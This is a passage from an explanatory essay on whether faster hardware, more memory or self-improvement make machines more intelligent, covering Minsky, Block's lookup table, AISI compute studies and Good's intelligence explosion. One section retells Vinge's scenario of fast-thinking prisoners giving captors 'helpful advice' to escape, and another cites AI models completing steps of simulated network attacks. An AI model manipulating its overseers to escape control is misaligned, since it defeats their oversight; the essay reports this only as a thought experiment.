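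Minsky then asked what makes people able to do such hard things so fast, and he answered with a list of methods. People break problems into smaller ones, describe things by their parts, look for causes, remember similar problems, share out scarce resources, plan before filling in the details, and look after their own welfare. None of these methods is about hardware. In his account, good methods make people fast at solving problems, so the sentence doesn't show that faster chips make machines more intelligent.

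Minsky's example of a scene with 50 features shows why methods matter. Such a scene has about a quadrillion possible combinations of features, he wrote, and without some way of grouping features into objects, nobody would ever see the same thing twice or learn from experience.

### What speed buys in a search

The same arithmetic limits what a faster machine can do by trying every possibility. Suppose a lock has a row of switches and only one setting opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A machine that tries a billion settings a second gets through every setting of 30 switches in about a second. A machine a million times as fast can handle only 20 more switches in the same time, because 2^20 is just over a million. With 100 switches, even the faster machine would need about 40 million years to try every setting.

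Researchers call this multiplying of possibilities the combinatorial explosion. It is worse in chess, where a player typically has around 30 moves to choose from. Looking one half-move (one move by one player) further ahead takes about 30 times as much computation. Since 30^4 is 810,000, a machine a million times faster could look about four half-moves further in the same time, or two more moves by each player.

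| Speed-up | Extra yes-or-no choices | Extra half-moves in chess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6 |

These figures are for a machine that examines every possibility, which no good chess program does. Most classical programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best, each extra half-move multiplies the work by the square root of 30, or about 5.5, instead of by 30. The same million-fold speed-up then lets the program search eight half-moves deeper instead of four, so speed helps more when the method is better.

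Some games also have a limit on how intelligently anyone can play them. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, pointed out that tic-tac-toe has a best strategy, which nobody can improve on by thinking faster. Chess has one too, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but no computer could carry it out, so more speed can always help. Hutter thought the real world was vastly richer than chess and possibly had no such limit. He doubted that people were already close to the limit but could not rule it out.

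### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's two kinds of superintelligence

People who expect a lot from speed usually imagine a whole mind running faster rather than a search. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this "weak superhumanity", though he didn't think it would be weak in practice. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Ten years for the prisoners would seem like about five minutes to the captors. Vinge argued that, given years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

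Vinge expected strong superhumanity to require more than faster thinking. He couldn't say exactly what it would be like, so he illustrated the difference with a dog: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave a more specific version in 2016. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much its thinking is sped up.

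Nobody has run the experiment, but it seems unlikely that a dog's mind would learn chess if it ran faster. An old dog is no closer to chess than a young one, so there is no progress for the extra time to extend. Hutter similarly pointed out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster. This is a good argument that speed alone is not enough, but it applies much less to a mind that can already read, calculate and correct its own mistakes. Vinge himself added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

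Bostrom gave the contrast its usual names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can solve problems that no human mind could solve in any reasonable time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains quality by comparing people with other animals, or people who have a mental ability with people who lack it.

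The words "in any reasonable time" matter because a person with pencil, paper and enough patience can carry out the steps of any computer program. At one step a second, a person would need almost 32 years to do what a processor does in one second at a billion steps. A person who thought a million times faster would need about 17 minutes. In principle, then, a fast enough person could do anything that a cleverer machine could do by computation. A dog couldn't, because it can't follow the instructions.

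In practice the difference is still large. More speed shortens every task by the same factor, but a good idea can shorten one task by a much larger factor. Trying every setting of the lock with 100 switches would take 40 million years at a quadrillion tries a second, but someone who notices that each switch clicks in the right position needs only about 100 tries. Bostrom seems to have agreed. He wrote on the website Edge that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more. He also thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the other. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, although that depends on whether machines can keep improving themselves.

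### When a fast mind has to wait

A lack of information may also limit how much a mind gains from thinking faster. Hutter compared speeding up a mind, its surroundings or both. If both speed up together, the difference shows only on an outside clock. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it has plenty of time but little information. Hutter expected the faster mind to make better decisions, but he suspected a limit to how much it could do with limited information.

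To a mind running at a million times human speed, a three-second sentence from a human colleague would seem to last about five weeks, and a laboratory culture that needs twelve hours to grow would take nearly 1,400 years. *Superintelligence 5* mentions making the mind very small or letting it live in a virtual world as partial remedies.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly applied this to progress in general. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he thinks that speeding up human thought can't speed up progress very much, because progress will soon have to wait for slower processes. A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, puts a number on this:

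speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that can go faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part goes. If the original process takes 1 unit of time, the part that can't go faster still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest takes *p*/*s*. The new total time is the sum of the two, so however large *s* gets, the whole process can't become more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

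Suppose that a biologist's project takes 100 days. She spends 60 of them reading, thinking and analysing results, and 40 waiting for cells to grow, so *p* is 0.6. If she thinks ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, which is 2.2 times as fast. If she thinks a million times faster, her 60 days of thinking take about five seconds, but the project still takes 40 days, which is only 2.5 times as fast. The limit is much higher if less of the work involves waiting:

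| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same, but the biologist could use her extra thinking time to design an experiment that answers the question in 4 days instead of 40. The project would then go 25 times as fast. She could also run several experiments side by side or learn more from old data. And some fields involve hardly any waiting. A mathematician mostly needs time to think, so *p* is close to 1.

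But experiments can also get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a physicist described how the first experiment on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, needed little more than a flake and a few wires, and won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, an experiment worth publishing needed a large flawless sheet, a layer of boron nitride, a second sheet on top and wires placed exactly. Another commenter claimed that the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000 while the number of significant advances stayed about the same. This would mean that a great deal of extra thinking barely sped up progress, but he hadn't put his counts online. The physicist replied that people probably count only the top-level discoveries and miss the many layers of work beneath them.

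Minsky's 1994 article contains a better argument for the value of extra time, though he didn't use it that way. He saw no sign that people were getting smarter, and asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes. Yet he agreed that people had learned a lot in two thousand years. If he was right about both, most of that knowledge came from more thinking by more people with better tools and records, not from better brains. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 2,200 years to think, the time since Archimedes, in about 19 hours.

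A single fast mind wouldn't repeat the history of science in 19 hours, because that history needed experiments and a steady supply of new people. But those 2,200 years do show that ordinary human minds can use more time to reach results their predecessors couldn't have, whereas dogs learned no science in the same period.

### What language models gain from more computation per question

Developers can measure how much extra thinking helps a language model by allowing it more tokens to work through each question before it answers, then seeing how much its score improves. A faster machine could do the same extra work in the original time, so the improvement also shows how much speed would help that model.

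The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the broadest recent test, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, very large token budgets on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Each model made ten attempts at each task. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it learned after each submission whether the answer was right. The researchers then compared the scores at the largest budget that evaluators typically allow with the scores at the much larger one:

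| Benchmark | What it tests | Tokens per attempt | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
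| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The software scores look flat partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a plainer account of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens as usual. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or missing. This fits Hutter's argument, since thinking longer about a patient doesn't reveal new facts about the patient.

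The gains also need some discounting. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right, so continuing could never lower a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. In real life, someone with a hard question usually has nobody to tell them when they have the right answer. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

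Longer thinking can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and inserted irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little reasoning and 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. A confused model probably writes more, so R1's long answers may have been a symptom of its confusion rather than the cause. The evidence on Opus 4 is stronger, because its accuracy also fell as the researchers raised its reasoning budget. They had designed these puzzles to find such failures, though, and found no similar decline on ordinary arithmetic tests.

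More recent research describes the same problem. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), each extra token helps less as models reason for longer, and models sometimes abandon correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also treats reasoning beyond a correct answer as potentially harmful. In *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026), a test of Google's Gemini models on video, the score rose steeply when average thinking went from 105 to 366 tokens, but only slightly when it nearly doubled to 718. At 1,021 tokens the score was a little lower. Some runs used different versions of Gemini, so the amount of thinking was not the only difference between them.

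On long tasks that allow checking, the gains from more computation last much longer. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased this length about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In an earlier AISI study of simulated attacks on computer networks, results rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, with no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in computation brings the same improvement, so a million-fold speed-up brings only six such improvements.

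In the same study, newer models improved performance far more than a tenfold increase in computation did. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by at most 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps that a model completed in a 32-step attack on a corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

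Better models also made better use of the extra computation. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models in their test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving on FrontierMath earlier than the newer ones. On the 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because the task was beyond it, which makes it the closest example in these experiments to Vinge's dog. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released seven months later, had the same budget and levelled off only after completing most of the steps.

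## Does storing more make a machine more intelligent?

The newer models in AISI's tests gained more from extra computation than the older ones, so something besides speed must make a model better. One candidate is how much it has stored. Minsky looked into how much people store and found that it was surprisingly little.

### What a person can learn in a century

The limit of about two bits a second in Minsky's million-fold argument came from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research who had reviewed many experiments on how much people remember of what they read, see and hear. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so two bits can pick out one item from four.

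Minsky imagined someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day for 100 years:

2 bits × 43,200 seconds a day × 36,525 days ≈ 3.2 billion bits

Minsky rounded the estimate of what a person remembers in a lifetime to three billion bits and pointed out that a compact disc could hold more. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage can hold more than 300 times that amount.

He also put the complete works of Shakespeare at about 130 million bits. At two bits a second, that takes 65 million seconds, or about 1,500 twelve-hour days, a little over four years. His figure looks too high, though. Shakespeare wrote fewer than a million words, which take up about 45 million bits as plain text, so the time would be just under a year and a half. Either way, a computer can copy them to a cheap memory stick in about a second.

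Merkle (1988) explained in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future. People studied some material and took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions to detect even vague memories. Landauer often had scores from a second group who had never seen the material, and he subtracted what an intelligent person could guess. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying.

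As an invented example, suppose people read a passage for a minute and then answer 50 questions, each with 16 equally likely answers. Picking one answer out of 16 takes four bits, because 2^4 is 16. If the readers know 30 more answers than people who never saw the passage, they have kept 30 × 4 = 120 bits from 60 seconds of reading, or two bits a second. According to Merkle, the measured rate was very close to two bits a second for pictures, words and music alike.

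Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult remembers about a billion bits, which is less than Minsky's total. Landauer allowed for forgetting, whereas Minsky added up a century of learning without it. Merkle thought Landauer's estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

The measure also excludes physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. Minsky admitted that nobody had good estimates for painting or skiing, but saw no reason why these skills shouldn't be similarly limited. A test may also miss some of what people retain, because it covers only the questions asked. The most important limit is stated in the title of Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

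### Why the brain has so much room to spare

Minsky estimated that the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. That is more than 30,000 for every bit he estimated a person remembers in a lifetime, so he thought the brain had plenty of room for memories.

More recent estimates make the gap look even larger. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives figures from the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who averaged activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. They found that people process only about 10 bits a second. A typist who copies 120 words a minute, at about five bits a word, works at this rate. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, a figure based on the eye, where each of six million cone cells puts out about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in all.

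This doesn't contradict Landauer, because people process 10 bits a second while doing something and retain two bits a second afterwards. Even someone who remembered everything they processed would collect only about 16 billion bits in Minsky's century of twelve-hour days. The brain's upper limit is much higher, at 500 trillion bits if each synapse stores about five.

| What the estimate counts | Bits |
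|---|---|
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | about 1 billion |
| A century of learning at 2 bits a second (Minsky) | about 3 billion |
| A century at 10 bits a second with nothing forgotten | about 16 billion |
| 100 trillion synapses at 5 bits each | 500 trillion |
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime (John von Neumann) | 10^20 |

One explanation is that most synapses do something other than store facts. Merkle pointed out that the brain is highly redundant, and that its many synapses don't necessarily all add to its memory. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their "hardware" is so much larger than what they store in it. If he was right, a machine with only enough storage for a lifetime's facts would lack the extra hardware needed to retrieve them that way.

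Merkle was more hopeful. He thought the small total meant that people could build a machine with human abilities using little more hardware than they had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware", a condition that is very hard to meet.

Comparing current language models with people doesn't resolve which estimate of human memory to use. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each come to about 6.5 trillion bits. This is about 2,000 times Minsky's lifetime total, but only a little over 1% of the upper limit for the synapses. Like synapses, the weights hold skills as well as facts, so the comparison with Landauer's figure makes the model's memory look larger relative to a person's than it is.

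### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that had nothing but storage. He was writing about the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's machine works like this:

1. A very large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
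2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

Ned Block imagined a machine that would reply sensibly to anything by looking up stored replies, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers would have thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games show only how good the grandmasters are.

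Nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^200, or 10^800, possible 200-word exchanges, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Block estimated 10^1,500 conversations for an hour-long test, assuming 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott assumed that the judge could type up to 500 characters a turn, mostly common words, and calculated more than 10^17,500 positions for 50 exchanges.

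Most strings of 200 words are nonsense, so 10^800 overstates the problem. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, used a more careful estimate of about five bits a word, which still leaves about 10^301 versions. He then worked out how long a conversation a table could cover:

longest test in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / (bits of conversation per second)

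The length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the table. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so every second multiplies the table by about 100,000. Shieber supposed that the whole universe was memory, with one bit in each of the smallest physically meaningful volumes. This comes to about 10^184 bits, or 2^611, enough for less than 37 seconds of conversation. A universe with ten times the radius would add 0.6 seconds. Since the machine also has to fetch each reply in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, could converse for less than six seconds. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber wrote that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

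Block had expected this kind of objection. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition that equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly. A definition has to hold in every possible world, including one where matter is infinitely divisible and the tapes would fit inside a head. The reply works against the definition, but a test can be good evidence of intelligence without defining it. McDermott quotes the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world. There, no table can get through an hour of conversation on any subject the judge chooses, so a machine that does must be using something other than a table.

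Another response is to redefine intelligence so that sensible replies count only if the machine produces them without an exponential explosion of search. This follows Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, who wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert that explosion. Block answered that the new definition concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the machine. He also asked what "avert" means. A table with some clever shortcuts might qualify if it means delaying the explosion for long enough, and people might not qualify if it means avoiding the explosion altogether.

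McDermott replied that anyone who found enough shortcuts to make the lookup table fit in the world would be doing serious AI research. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep", for example, the table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name and recalls it later needs only one branch, but it no longer just looks things up.

McDermott also doubted that the table would be unintelligent if it did exist. Programmers often replace a calculation with stored results to save time. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could in principle turn it into a table without anyone thinking up the replies. He argued that the table might have whatever mental states the original program had. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner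 processes. One version of this objection is that a table recorded last year couldn't discuss the latest news. Block had already replied that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and that this didn't make him less intelligent.

On both Block's account and McDermott's, something has to work out a sensible reply before the lookup table can store it. Stored replies can then replace the thinking, but the memory needed grows so fast that this works only when there are few possible questions.

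### Several ways of knowing three

Minsky explained why storing answers isn't the same as having knowledge, although he was writing about ordinary programs and not Block's table. His example in *Why People Think Computers Can't* was STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra word problems. In one problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill, and their ages add up to 92. (Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56.) STUDENT treated "is" as "equals" and "Bill's father's uncle" as a phrase that resembled "Bill's father", but it had no knowledge that age is related to time.

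Minsky didn't think it was worth arguing about whether the program STUDENT "really" understood the words. Its designer had given it a couple of hundred facts and tricks, and Minsky asked whether several hundred thousand might be enough to capture meaning. He didn't dismiss the idea that a machine could come to understand by storing more, but what mattered was how the stored things were connected.

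He used numbers to show this. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had defined five as the set of all sets with five members, which led to paradoxes that they could remove only by making the theory too complicated for everyday use. Minsky thought nobody knows a number by a single definition like this. A child has many ways to recognise three things:

- Count them aloud while pointing, touching each thing once and none of them twice.
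- Match them one to one with a standard set of three, which can be the words "one, two, three".
- See them as a group of two and a group of one.
- See them as a square with one corner missing.

Five has more of these, because it splits into two and three or one and four, and its dots can form a pentagon, a W or a star. Stories add still more. The three bears are two parents and a child. Their porridge is too hot, too cold and just right, which is a different kind of three, with two extremes and a compromise.

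Minsky thought it was foolish to ask which way of representing the number three is its real meaning, because none of them is. He argued that someone who knows a number in only one way doesn't really understand it, because they get stuck as easily as a program with a single representation. This was also his explanation of why people say that a pupil who learns by rote doesn't understand. He joked that mathematicians, by contrast, prefer long chains of definitions because they want to get stuck as soon as anything is wrong.

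Having more connections isn't enough by itself, since Minsky warned that making too many indiscriminately "will turn a mind to mush". His account fits Landauer's guess about spare hardware, because a brain that holds each fact in several linked forms needs far more room than the facts alone would. Minsky supported his account with examples, not experiments, but others can test its prediction that knowledge held in only one way should fail when a question changes its form.

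### Memorised answers and new problems

Users can ask a language model an unlimited range of questions, but a benchmark contains only a fixed set. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. The answers take two bits each, or about 28,000 bits in all, so a table of them would be small enough to build. At Landauer's rate, a person could learn them in about four hours, not counting the time it takes to learn to recognise the questions.

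Researchers check whether models have seen a test before by hiding one of the answer options and asking the model to fill it in. A person who had never seen the question could suggest a sensible option, but would rarely match the exact wording of a wrong one. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), leading commercial models reconstruct missing MMLU options far more often than expected by chance. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 gave the exact wording 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess, such as those that form a series of numbers, and a model that has seen a question may still work out the answer. But a high MMLU score clearly doesn't reflect reasoning alone.

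Another check for memorisation is to reword the question. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes the hypothesis that memorised content is more sensitive to changes in the input than general knowledge is. This check is close to Minsky's test for rote learning.

*Memory Dial* (2026) reports a more direct experiment on whether storing more helps. The researchers trained language models with an adjustable setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how strongly training pushes a model to memorise, then tested each model on questions it had and hadn't seen. On GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the seen questions rose steadily as the setting went up, while accuracy on the unseen ones stayed about the same. Accuracy on unseen questions was similarly stable across all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. However, GPT-2 Small is a tiny model from 2019, and memorising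 particular test questions is very different from acquiring wide knowledge.

Sometimes a network memorises first and finds the rule later. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described small networks that learned arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96, where the answers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained one network on half of the possible problems. It got almost all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a similar network had learned to add by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. Training also pushed the weights to stay small, and this general method needed smaller weights than memorising the answers did. That pressure helped the network stop relying on stored answers, and it got better at new sums when it did.

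Stored knowledge can still help with new problems. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tests language models on positions that range from well-studied openings, which a model can recall, to new ones, which it has to work out. The paper's distinction between recall and the ability to handle new problems draws on François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills. Every model played worse as relevant earlier knowledge became scarcer, which shows that knowing similar positions helped. Human players also do better in openings they have studied, so the decline doesn't prove that the models only memorise.

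There is also no sharp line between remembering and generalising. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, models can recall passages word for word, but they can also piece a memory together from several partly overlapping texts. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation may be a prerequisite for generalising well. This makes sense if a model needs to remember several cases before it can find what they have in common.

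In the 1982 essay, Minsky described a kind of programming he called "do something sensible", in which a program remembers a lot about its past and looks for the methods that worked best on similar problems. A bigger memory helps such a program as long as it can recognize which old problems resemble the new one. Block's table can't do this, because it only finds exact matches.

In 2021, Google researchers tested whether training on a wider range of tasks helps a model with unfamiliar kinds of task. They sorted more than 60 sets of language tasks into 12 types, such as translation and answering questions, and trained a model to follow instructions on every type except the one they were going to test. When neither model saw any worked examples, it beat GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 sets of tasks. It also did better on the type left out when the researchers had trained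 it on more of the others. This shows that breadth helps, but the model had already read a huge amount of text that probably included similar tasks, so the result doesn't show how much breadth helps with tasks unlike anything a model has read.

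## Machines that improve themselves

In the tests of speed and storage, people made all the improvements by giving a model more computation, more text or a better training method. Minsky expected machines to take over this work one day, and he thought this would make them more intelligent than humans.

### The argument of 1966

Minsky's argument takes up only a few sentences of his 1966 article. Scientific American reprinted most of them, and Arthur C. Clarke quoted some of the rest in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). Step by step, it goes like this:

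1. To improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one.
2. There is no inherent reason why a machine couldn't have both.
3. A program with a model of its own workings can treat self-improvement as one more problem, and use its problem-solving power on it.
4. Once people have devised programs that can really do this, a rapid evolutionary process will begin.
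5. Nobody should expect machines to approach human intelligence and then get no further.

Minsky wrote that the programs of 1966 were not quite smart enough, because they could only improve programs much simpler than themselves.

Programs can recognise improvements more easily in some fields than in others. A chess program can play its new version against its old one and count the wins. A program that gives marriage advice has no such test and might need years to find out whether a change made its advice better. Minsky also gave no reason in these sentences why the process would be rapid. Each improvement might make the next one harder to find, in which case the process would begin but then become very slow.

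His last step doesn't depend on the others. Engineers could keep improving human-level machines without the machines' help, so progress would stop there only if something made that level special. In 1982, Minsky gave a reason to doubt that it is special. He wrote that evolution must have constrained the wiring of human brains in many ways, but that people can wire machines however they like.

One possible reply is that a machine that learns by imitating people may level off near human ability, because it runs out of examples of better thinking. This is a real concern for imitation, but less so for learning from results. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and surpassed the best players within days, although success is harder to measure in most activities than in Go. Minsky's last step is therefore a good argument that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but it doesn't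 show how far beyond it machines would get.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965) published an argument of this kind before Minsky did, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

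Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that already beats every person at everything. Minsky's process only requires a program with some understanding of itself, so it could start well below the human level and explain how a machine gets there. Good's argument also has a gap, because a machine that is better than any one engineer isn't necessarily better than the thousands of engineers who design computers together. Copying the machine closes this gap if people can afford to run enough copies.

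Good did not get the idea from Minsky's article. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper came from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964, more than two years before Minsky's article came out.

Minsky may have got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, but no document shows it. The passages that *Scientific American* and Clarke quoted don't mention Good. Minsky also had no need to borrow the idea of a self-improving machine, since the Dartmouth proposal he co-wrote in the 1950s had already named it as a problem to work on. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions of the subject, including Turing's from 1950 and 1951 and one by Good from 1959. Good seems to deserve the credit for the explosion, but the idea of self-improving machines behind it was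 already common.

In 1968 Clarke quoted Minsky, predicted a "chain reaction" in which a generation of computers might last only a few months, and then turned to Good. The sentences he quoted from Minsky contain no such timetable. The disputed *Life* prediction, in which a machine reaches genius level in a few months, is closer to Clarke's version than to Minsky's.

Later writers have mostly started from Good's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, treated the intelligence explosion as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to improve itself.

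### Learning how to learn

In his 1982 essay, Minsky suggested that something similar happens in people. He didn't believe that geniuses were basically different from others. Intense interest in a subject is common, he argued, and so are skill, stubbornness and common sense, but outstanding people have an unusual combination of them. He thought the simplest explanation for how much they learned was that they had come across better ways to learn.

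Minsky compared two children. One learns to rearrange its building blocks in clever ways, and the other learns to rearrange how it learns. Each better way of learning helps the second child find still better ones, which might lead to "exponential learning growth". He thought few children do this because the reward comes so late. A child can soon fill a pail with sand, but a child who works on how to learn has nothing to show for a long time. He also suspected that evolution weeds out the genes for genius, since no culture could survive if everyone found different ways to think.

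Minsky offered this as a hypothesis and gave no measurements. It also fits badly with his claim twelve years later that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else. If learning to learn compounded for long, the gap would be far larger. Both claims could be true if the brain sets a limit, since children can change how they use their brains but can't add to them or rewire them at will.

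A machine might not have this limit. Minsky thought people could give machines ways to examine their own mechanisms while running, and that a program could keep up with itself by storing records. He suggested that any really robust problem-solver might have to understand itself well enough to change itself. In 1982, though, he wrote that nobody knew how to make programs improve themselves "in interesting ways", and that doing so might not be wise.

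Current practice differs from what Minsky expected. Language models now help to write the code that trains their successors, although neither the models nor their developers understand in much detail how the networks work. The models and developers try a change, test it and keep whatever scores better. This kind of improvement has depended more on recognising a better result than on a system understanding its own workings.

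### When does improvement run away?

A simple equation shows what "rapid" requires:

dI/dt = *c* · I^*r*

Here *I* is the machine's ability, *dI/dt* is how fast that ability is growing, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures how much the machine's present ability helps it improve further. If *r* is 0, a better machine improves no faster than a worse one.

When ability doubles, the rate of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^*r*. The next doubling has twice as far to go, so it takes 2/2^*r* = 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

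| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2 years |

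If *r* is below 1, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at regular intervals, which is the exponential growth that Minsky imagined for the child. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With *r* at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before then, but a great many doublings might happen first.

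Ability also grows without limit when *r* is below 1, so a machine could pass the human level without an explosion. Minsky's claim that machines won't stop there therefore doesn't require a high *r*, but his claim that the process will be rapid does.

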